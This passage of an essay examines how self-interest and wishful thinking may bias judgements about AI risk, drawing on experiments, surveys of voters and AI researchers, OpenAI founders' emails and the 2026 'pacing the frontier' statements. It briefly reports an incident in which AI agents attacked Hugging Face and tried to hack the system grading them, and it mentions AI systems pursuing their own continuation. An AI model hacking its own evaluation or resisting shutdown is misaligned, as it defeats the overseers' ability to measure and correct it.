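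The majority's answer to the standard question isn't necessarily a mistake. In a world of eight billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion more, so the first difference is greater for anyone who counts only people alive today. Schubert and colleagues argue that many participants had not thought about the future, because a reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. But the reminder was a strong hint, because it asked people to consider the long-term consequences and then told them what these were.

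The results also suggest that few people are indifferent to extinction. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called it bad, and on average they rated how strongly they felt it needed preventing at 6 out of 7. Yudkowsky's remark about people who say humanity may not deserve to survive therefore describes a minority at most.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tested more directly whether people respond to scale. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority. About half the participants answered this question straight away, and their median answer was 20 per cent. The others first answered a similar question about everyone dying in a city of one million, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5 per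 cent.

Humanity is about 8,000 times larger than such a city. If thinking about the city first halved the answer, people's initial answers probably didn't reflect the size of the loss very well. But the comparison had no detectable effect on how much people prioritised preventing extinction over healthcare, education and other current needs. In another experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by its consequences didn't change people's priorities either. This looks like scope neglect, although some people may have doubted that more money would reduce the risk by much.

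These studies measured how bad or important people think extinction is, but they did not test whether the size of the loss makes people misjudge how likely extinction is.

### From a month's income to AGI

None of these experiments had stakes close to those of AGI. The largest reward was about $130, and the worst outcomes were mild electric shocks and losses of a few pounds. Participants waited only seconds for the shocks or losses and could not prevent them. A disaster caused by AGI could kill everyone, but it might be years away, and some of the people judging the risk could help prevent it. Engelmann and colleagues say future experiments should examine whether wishful thinking depends on how long people wait and whether they can act to avoid the harm.

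Enke and colleagues' finding is the safest of these to apply to AGI. Raising the reward to a month's income barely improved answers to the harder questions, and a 1999 review of earlier research had found no replicated study in which incentives alone eliminated such errors. A larger reward could still give people a reason to learn a better method. We can also reasonably expect people who fear an AI disaster to sometimes read ambiguous evidence too favourably, since Engelmann's team found this bias with both shocks and losses and in three kinds of visual task. Any estimate of how large the bias would be is a guess.

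It is also a guess that the bias would grow with the stakes. Mayraz (2013), in *Wishful Thinking*, a later paper on the wheat experiment, gives the formula behind the *Priors and Desires* model, in which it does:

biased odds = unbiased odds × e^(ψ × difference in payoff)

The payoff is the difference between what a person gets if the hoped-for outcome happens and what they get if it doesn't. ψ measures the person's optimism and is negative for pessimists. Suppose an engineer will receive £1,000 if her company's system proves safe, and that this multiplies the odds she gives to its being safe by 1.1. If ten times the money counts as ten times the payoff, £10,000 would multiply those odds by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, and £100,000 would multiply them by 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000.

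Most people value their own lives at more than £100,000. On these numbers, an optimist would be virtually certain that AI won't kill everyone, and an equally strong pessimist would be virtually certain that it will. But the median estimate among the AI researchers cited earlier was 5 per cent, which is far from certain either way. So if the bias follows anything like this formula, it must level off somewhere.

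Engelmann and colleagues suggest a model in which people can easily deceive themselves, but only as far as the ambiguity of the evidence allows. This fits the small difference they found between losses of 10 pence and £5. If the same limit applies to AI, fear of human extinction might distort an engineer's judgement no more than fear of losing her job, and clearer evidence would help her more than a reminder of the stakes. But nobody has tested this model with losses much larger than £5.

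## Surveys of the public and of AI experts

The people in these experiments stood to lose a few pounds, while surveys reach people with much more at stake, including voters who fear for their jobs and researchers whose careers depend on AI. But survey respondents are not randomly assigned to a party or employer, so a difference of opinion between two groups can have many causes.

### Party and public opinion

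Republicans and Democrats in the United States are about equally worried about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in June 2025. Two years earlier, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats. In 2026, a YouGov poll found that 66 per cent of Republicans and 71 per cent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

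The parties differ more over whom to trust with AI and how strictly to regulate it. The table shows the worry figures alongside two questions about trust, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The last three rows come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). Researchers surveyed largely the same people for that report in the spring and summer of 2026.

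| Opinion | Period | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 to 2025 | 59% to 50% | 46% to 51% | 13 to 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 to 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% | 16 to 13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 to 2026 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% | 1 to 12 |
| Government has regulated AI too little | Spring to summer 2026 | 53% to 58% | 77% to 80% | 24 to 22 |
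| Oppose new data centres in their area | Spring to summer 2026 | 39% to 54% | 57% to 69% | 18 to 15 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | Spring to summer 2026 | 38% to 36% | 45% to 41% | 7 to 5 |

The gap between the parties clearly widened only over companies. Republicans were more distrustful of the government than Democrats in 2024, but Democrats were more distrustful in 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. This looks like group loyalty, since people in both parties trusted the government more when their own side ran it. It may also be a sensible response to events. The question was about whichever government held office, and the new president opposed slowing AI down, so a Democrat who wanted strict rules had a good reason to lose confidence.

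That explanation works less well for the companies, which were mostly the same ones in both years. Democrats may have expected the companies to behave worse under a government that would not restrain them, or may have come to see them as allies of the other party. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI, is harder to explain by party loyalty. Opposition among Republicans rose by 15 points in about four months, although the Republican president wanted AI development to go faster. The survey re-interviewed 93 per cent of its earlier respondents, so most of the rise came from people changing their minds rather than from differences in who was surveyed. The question was about data centres "in your area", and respondents may have cared more about a threat to their own neighbourhood than about their party's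 position.

The campaign for the November 2026 elections doesn't seem to have turned AI into a dispute between the parties. A month before the vote, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported concern in both parties about how fast AI is developing, and few people thought either party would handle AI better. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1 per cent. Opponents of data centres nevertheless won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But none of these results compares the same people's views before and after the election, so a small shift along party lines could have gone unnoticed.

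People's experience with AI predicts their opinions of it more strongly than their party does. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 54 per cent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike it may also avoid it. Nearly every comparison between groups of experts has the same problem of separating cause from effect.

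### How worried AI researchers are

Katja Grace led large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) summarises the latest, for which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

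Alexander points out that most of these researchers were academics with no ties to a company, so a wish to promote AI companies can't explain their worry. This is a fair argument, but academics have other interests. Those who do safety research would presumably get more grants if it were given higher priority.

Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered how this would affect the 2023 survey, in which about 40 per cent of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. If worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond, the true share would be nearer 20 per cent. Under the same assumption, a view held by half of the respondents in 2024 would be held by a quarter of all researchers. Nobody knows the real ratio, or whether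 worried researchers were more likely to respond.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, compared with 16.2 per cent in the 2023 survey of researchers. The two questions differed slightly and were asked more than two years apart, but the largest difference is probably self-selection, since the audience had chosen to attend.

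The people who run surveys have interests too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which produces Grace's surveys, had received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had supported campaigns about AI's existential risks, so some researchers suspected that the movement had influenced the wording of the questions. The funding is a reason to examine the wording, but it isn't evidence that the wording is flawed. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), different respondents answered different versions of the extinction question, so critics can check whether the result depends on the wording.

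### Whether the worried know more

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested a different explanation for disagreement, which is that sceptics have never encountered the arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, who rated their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety and then said how far they agreed with statements about AI's risks.

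One of those ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Answers differed more on whether people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that this is always possible, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

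Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the data fit at least two other explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who find the arguments silly stop reading. A small number of safety researchers could also produce most of the correlation. Their average answers are all consistent with only seven of them having replied. If those seven made up 8 per cent of the sample and rated their familiarity 2.5 points higher than everyone else, on a scale where ratings typically varied by 1.3 points, they would produce a correlation of about −0.2 on their own, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

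A short experiment within the survey provided little support for the unfamiliarity theory. Each person read one of four passages chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of the effect years of study might have, and only 87 people got past this stage.

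The sample has other weaknesses. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. The comparison between industry and academia is also very uncertain because, judging from the averages, only 14 people from industry appear to have answered. Industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), as one might expect if their jobs influenced them. But they also disagreed more strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time.

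The survey found that people's hopes about AGI were correlated with their beliefs about it. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8. Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, since people eager for AGI would like it to be controllable. Sound reasoning would also produce it, because someone who thinks AGI would be easy to switch off has less reason to delay it.

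### What the two sides disagree about

Bias in forecasting would matter less if people disagreed about AI risk mainly because of their values or the facts they had heard. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined the sources of disagreement using transcripts of 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast, which often features AI researchers. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unspoken ones. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' to find the points where the two could not both be right.

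On extinction, 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and 11 per cent about values. Facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39 per cent. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regarded human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a network of well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Forecasts also mattered in the argument over jobs, where they accounted for nearly half of the basic disagreements. Values mattered more in discussions of AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

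In a long joint study, opposing forecasters also traced their disagreement more to causes and forecasts than to morals. Feedback on such claims is slow, and motivated reasoning can affect them most. But the podcast study can't show that it affected the guests' views, because it covers the reasons they gave and not how they reached those views. A founder who had talked himself into optimism would still defend it with forecasts of gradual progress, and a campaigner who had talked herself into exaggerating the danger would still defend her view with forecasts of sudden progress. One host also invited all the guests, so the proportions may differ among researchers who never appear on podcasts.

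### Why a link between employer and belief proves little

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a clearer split by employer. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that can do AI research, which might design a better successor that then does the same. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Most of those with little concern about the risks were academics.

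The split is evidence against the simple suspicion that company employees play down the danger for financial reasons. Some interviewees explained it by saying that "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. One said that employees had watched sceptics' arguments fail year after year. More sceptical participants said that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do because they answer to investors.

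Academics also face pressures. One participant said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned fear of losing funding. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. Workplace pressure may therefore influence professors' doubts as much as it influences employees' confidence.

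Interviews can't show which explanation is right, and only 25 of the 182 people invited to these ones accepted. A much larger survey couldn't tell the explanations apart either. In a hypothetical group of 100 new graduates, half expect AGI soon. Companies hire 50 of the graduates and universities hire the rest. If beliefs decide where people go, the companies might hire 40 believers and 10 doubters, leaving 10 believers and 40 doubters for the universities. Alternatively, each might hire 25 believers and 25 doubters, and over the next few years 15 of the companies' doubters might become believers while 15 of the universities' believers become doubters. Either way, a survey at the end would find that 80 per cent of the graduates in companies and 20 per cent of those in universities were believers.

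Even if the jobs did change people's minds, the cause could be money, friendship or knowledge. Employees see unreleased systems, so their new beliefs may be better informed. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to track the same people through job changes and check their forecasts.

| Explanation | Beliefs after joining | Beliefs after leaving | Accuracy of short-range forecasts |
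|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs led to the job | Little change | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Rewards or friendships shaped beliefs | Move towards colleagues' views | Drift back | No better than outsiders' |
| Insiders know more | Move towards colleagues' views | Last until the knowledge is out of date | Better than outsiders' |

The researchers would need to survey people several times before they change jobs, since people may move because their views have already changed. If an engineer resigned after coming to fear her company's work, a survey that began on the day she left would miss the change that led her to resign. The interviews included four people who had left leading companies, and their views about the path to automated research were mixed, but four people who left for their own reasons can't show whether changing jobs changes people's views.

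It would be better still to compare applicants a company only just hired with those it only just rejected. The two groups should be similar at first, so a difference that emerged later would probably come from the job. Comparing employees with outside testers who have the same access to unreleased systems but own no shares could separate the effect of knowledge from that of financial reward. Both groups might still grow fond of a system they worked with every day, so this comparison would isolate the effect of money better than the effect of familiarity.

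A few people's beliefs about AI were recorded before they worked in the industry. Alexander notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was already discussing in 2013 the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. His job can't have caused that earlier belief, but it could have affected later judgements, such as whether Anthropic's own systems were safe enough to release.

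Employees also sometimes take positions that seem to go against their employers' interests. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatures are some evidence that salaries don't dictate opinions, but not very strong evidence. The statement asked for the means to slow every company, so it wouldn't put the signatories' own employers at a disadvantage, and people dispute whether companies gain from such warnings. The signatories were also self-selected, and a public list can create social pressure to sign.

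### Forecasters who changed their minds in 2026

Some forecasters revised their views sharply in 2026 without changing jobs. That November, the AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters behind the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. Before the revision, even the forecaster with the earliest date had seen only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. In the same month, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

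These revisions are evidence that the forecasters were not merely rationalising, since people defending a fixed conclusion would have had little reason to change their dates. Admitting a mistake in public is also hard, so their willingness to do it suggests that they cared about accuracy. But biased people can respond to evidence too, as Cara did after her company's safety test.

The AI Futures Project warns about AI's dangers, and moving its forecast to an earlier date makes those warnings more urgent. It also brings the forecast back towards the year in the title of the group's best-known work, AI 2027. A move to a later date would have been stronger evidence that the forecasters could resist their own interests. Similarly, an AI company that had told investors to expect AGI within two years would provide stronger evidence of this if it admitted that it needed ten.

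Critics can assess such a revision without guessing at anyone's motives. Suppose a forecaster raises her probability that this kind of AI will arrive by the end of 2027 from 25 to 60 per cent. Her odds have risen from 1:3 to 3:2, so she is treating the new evidence as having a Bayes factor of 4.5. Critics can then ask whether the apparent speed-up at one company is really 4.5 times as likely if such AI will arrive by then as if it won't.

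A longer record of forecasts would make bias easier to detect. If a forecaster expects to move her date earlier next year, she ought to move it now, so an unbiased forecaster's revisions should not be predictable. A long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that she had kept giving new evidence too little weight, perhaps because she was attached to her old forecast or afraid of looking foolish. One large revision isn't enough to show this. Two groups revising their dates in the same month don't count as two independent confirmations, since both may have relied on the same few reports from AI companies.

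People will soon be able to check forecasts for 2027 against what happened, which is an advantage over forecasts for the 2040s. The exception for a deliberate slowdown could make this harder, because forecasters and critics might disagree about whether a slowdown was large enough to excuse a wrong forecast.

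## Case reports from those who build AI and those who warn about it

Private emails and diaries can show how people came to their beliefs, which surveys seldom record. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made an unusual number of these documents public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, includes a May 2015 email to Musk from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December, the two men and a group of researchers founded OpenAI.

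### "Someone less careful will build it"

People who build AI while thinking it dangerous still defend themselves mainly with Altman's reasoning. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, applies it to countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The American government has used the same argument against slowing down at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

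The argument holds only if other people will build AI whatever the newcomer does, and will be less careful about it. The newcomer must also have a fair chance of building it first or of making the others more careful, and the newcomer's joining must not speed everyone up so much that the gain disappears.

Suppose a rival working alone would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful newcomer would have a 10 per cent chance. If the newcomer joins and is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But competition makes both companies hurry. If that adds six percentage points to each company's risk, the total is 21 per cent and the newcomer has made things worse. Joining helps only if

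chance of finishing first × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk added by hurrying

In this example, which also assumes that the rival would certainly succeed alone, the left side is five points. If the rival had a 30 per cent chance of failing or giving up, staying out would leave a risk of only 14 per cent, so joining would be a slight mistake even if nobody hurried.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei relies more on setting an example than on finishing first, an approach he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If such examples cut the rival's risk by six points, that would be worth another three points in the sum above, because the rival finishes first half the time. Amodei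 concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence and could set the same example from second place.

The argument can be sound, but it is easy to misuse because the person who wants to build AI also estimates all the numbers. Suppose an honest estimate gives the newcomer a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, puts the two risks at 16 and 12 per cent, and assumes that hurrying adds three points of risk. The benefit is then 1.2 points and the harm three. A hopeful founder might instead estimate a 50 per cent chance of finishing first, risks of 20 and 10 per cent, and two points for hurrying, which makes the benefit five points and the harm two. None of these changes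 is large, and each would be hard to prove wrong.

Fear of a rival pushes the estimates in the same direction. In February 2016, Musk told his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Anyone who overestimates a competitor will also overestimate the need for a new company to stop it, though the advice may be good for business. Musk was worried about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in a 2017 email that Musk feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". In the same email, they objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let him become a dictator himself. Musk later left, and started another AI company in 2023. Amodei and his colleagues had already left to start Anthropic,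 and each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about.

Someone who sincerely believes the argument should want an agreement that would make it unnecessary. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project takes this position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree less about the argument than about how hard to try for an agreement that would make it unnecessary.

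### What OpenAI's founders wrote down

OpenAI's founding statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, called for a research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". The founders had thought about how self-interest might interfere. In June 2015, Altman proposed paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their fortunes would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Musk thought the shares would themselves confuse people's incentives. In November, in an email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

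Competition and group loyalty appeared almost immediately. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff huge counteroffers, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later he reported that the team felt great and was joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. By February, Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should spend whatever it took to hire the best people.

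The emails also show the founders giving different reasons in private and in public for sharing their research. In January 2016, someone warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later. When a fact-checker from *Wired* asked about openness in March, Brockman drafted an answer saying that OpenAI would always do whatever was most likely to benefit the world, which for now meant giving away its research. He left out recruitment, although he said that OpenAI might later withhold dangerous technology. The two reasons are compatible, since a company that wants to help the world needs good researchers. But a reader of the public answer could not have known that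 openness also helped OpenAI compete.

In September 2017, when the founders were arguing with Musk over control, Brockman wrote in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Fortune (2026), he also thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He has since testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

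The journal is good evidence that Brockman thought about money while deciding OpenAI's future, but it doesn't show that money settled the matter, because he also worried about control. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses Musk of picking out fragments that mean something very different in context. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits, the judge ruled that Brockman's notes could be read in more than one way. One reading supported Musk's claim of fraud, which was enough to send the case to trial. Even if Brockman had cared only about becoming a billionaire, a non-profit might still have been unable to raise enough money to compete with Google.

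Page Hedley, a former colleague, remembers a similar preoccupation. Amodei hired Hedley in 2017 to advise OpenAI on ethics, and Hedley suggested a coalition of AI companies to avoid a dangerous arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker*, in an interview Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of an old argument in which Hedley disagreed with Brockman.

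In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter telling the board to resign and threatening to leave for Microsoft. The signatories treated it as a sign of unfitness that the directors had told managers it "would be consistent with the mission" to allow the company to be destroyed. But the founders had promised to put a good outcome for everyone above the institution's own interests, which could mean that OpenAI ought to close in some circumstances.

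Many OpenAI employees had a financial reason to sign the letter supporting Altman, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Loyalty was another reason, since people who hesitated could watch their colleagues' names appear on the list. But the board had also explained very little, so a reasonable employee with no shares and no friends at the company might have concluded that the directors were damaging it for no good reason. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed too. The letter shows how strongly the staff backed Altman, but not how many people signed for each reason.

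### The statements of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, employees across the industry were asking for help in slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company could risk slowing down alone. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved aligning and monitoring AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

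Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon but kept his job. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress,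 and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others.

According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Altman agreed within hours and promised to accept evaluators too. Musk replied only "Dario is right". Two days later, President Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy". *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) adds that the Chinese authorities and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also dismissed the warnings. Huang later said that if companies really could not contain their models, "we have to shut the labs down". But *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models* (Dellinger, 2026) makes clear that he did not believe this was the situation, so the remark committed him to little.

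In November, more than two dozen people described internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic to the journalist Madison Mills. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer thought their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

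The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are presumably more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the report fits poorly with the simplest version of Bénabou's account, in which leaders' optimism spreads down through an organisation. Many of these employees were alarmed even though they owned shares and had optimistic bosses.

### Self-deception, strategy or a race nobody can leave

Ben Goertzel, who leads his own AGI project, reads Amodei's essay as a case of self-deception. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) argues that evolution gave people conflicting selfish and group-minded drives, and that life in large societies worsens the conflict. To avoid the pain of failing to satisfy one or the other, people tell themselves flattering stories about how well they balance the two. On this account, Amodei may sincerely believe that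 he wants to slow down for humanity's sake, although ambition and rivalry also drive him.

This plausibly describes people in general, and Goertzel admits he has been carried away by grandiosity more than once. But a theory that applies to everyone gives no particular reason to doubt Amodei. It applies equally to Goertzel's view that AGI is much less dangerous than campaigners think. The word "precalculatedly" in his title also suggests a deliberate trick rather than self-deception, which would need different evidence.

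Amodei holds that careful work can make AI's risks acceptably small. Mowshowitz says that Amodei "has to take this position" because Anthropic's strategy would otherwise make no sense. Amodei writes that if his company ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". The promise may be sincere, but it depends on Anthropic's leaders reaching a conclusion they have strong reasons to avoid. It would reassure outsiders more if Amodei named the test results that would change the leaders' minds.

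Others say the companies' conduct doesn't match their words. In the LessWrong forum post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) recalls that the same chief executives signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and then sped up. After they agreed to pace the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that seemed to beat previous records. The post also contrasts Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in 2024 with Amodei's earlier remark that companies shouldn't be racing ahead. It concludes that people should ignore anything the companies say about AI's risks.

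Amodei could answer that he had proposed a slower pace, not a halt. By November, Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised. OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced development after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

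New releases alone can't show whether the leaders mean what they say, because a sincere company that feared losing to a reckless competitor would keep releasing models, just as an insincere one would. A better test is what a company does to help everyone slow down together. A sincere company should welcome binding rules that also apply to its rivals, while a company that only wanted credit for caution would try to weaken them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, warned in September that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to achieve the opposite. Lobbying records would therefore be more informative than Musk's three words. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that it is easy to call for pacing and much harder to defend a particular way of doing it.

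Many critics think the warnings are a corporate strategy. Quartz described an earlier essay by Amodei, from January, as partly a "positioning statement". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slowdown. Karpf thinks the company's chief executive should not set the rules. Amodei argues that coordination would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account a joint slowdown would not go against Anthropic's interests.

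In his reply, Alexander makes three arguments against a stronger charge, that the companies invented or exaggerated the danger to impress customers, distract from present harms or get competitors banned.

Alexander first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, as the surveys of AI researchers suggest. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, became prominent campaigners in 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had only just left Google. That doesn't help the critics much, since Hinton resigned so that he could speak freely. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried.

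Alexander's second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Besides the 2013 discussion mentioned earlier, he quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said he feared that competing developers would neglect safety and hoped they could be made to cooperate. This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears for investors, but it doesn't explain why he called for a slowdown in September 2026 rather than a year earlier.

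Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Telling the public that your product might kill everyone is a risky way to sell it, and in this case the president called the warning a conspiracy. But people sometimes adopt bad strategies, and a warning could also frighten some customers and impress others.

Together these arguments make it very unlikely that the companies simply made up the danger. They are much weaker against Karpf's view that a leader can be honestly afraid and still favour a remedy that suits his company. An engineer's blog post, *We Should Slow Down* (2026), likewise supports a slowdown while expressing concern that competition and the need to justify huge valuations are driving both leading companies.

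### The same charges against those who warn

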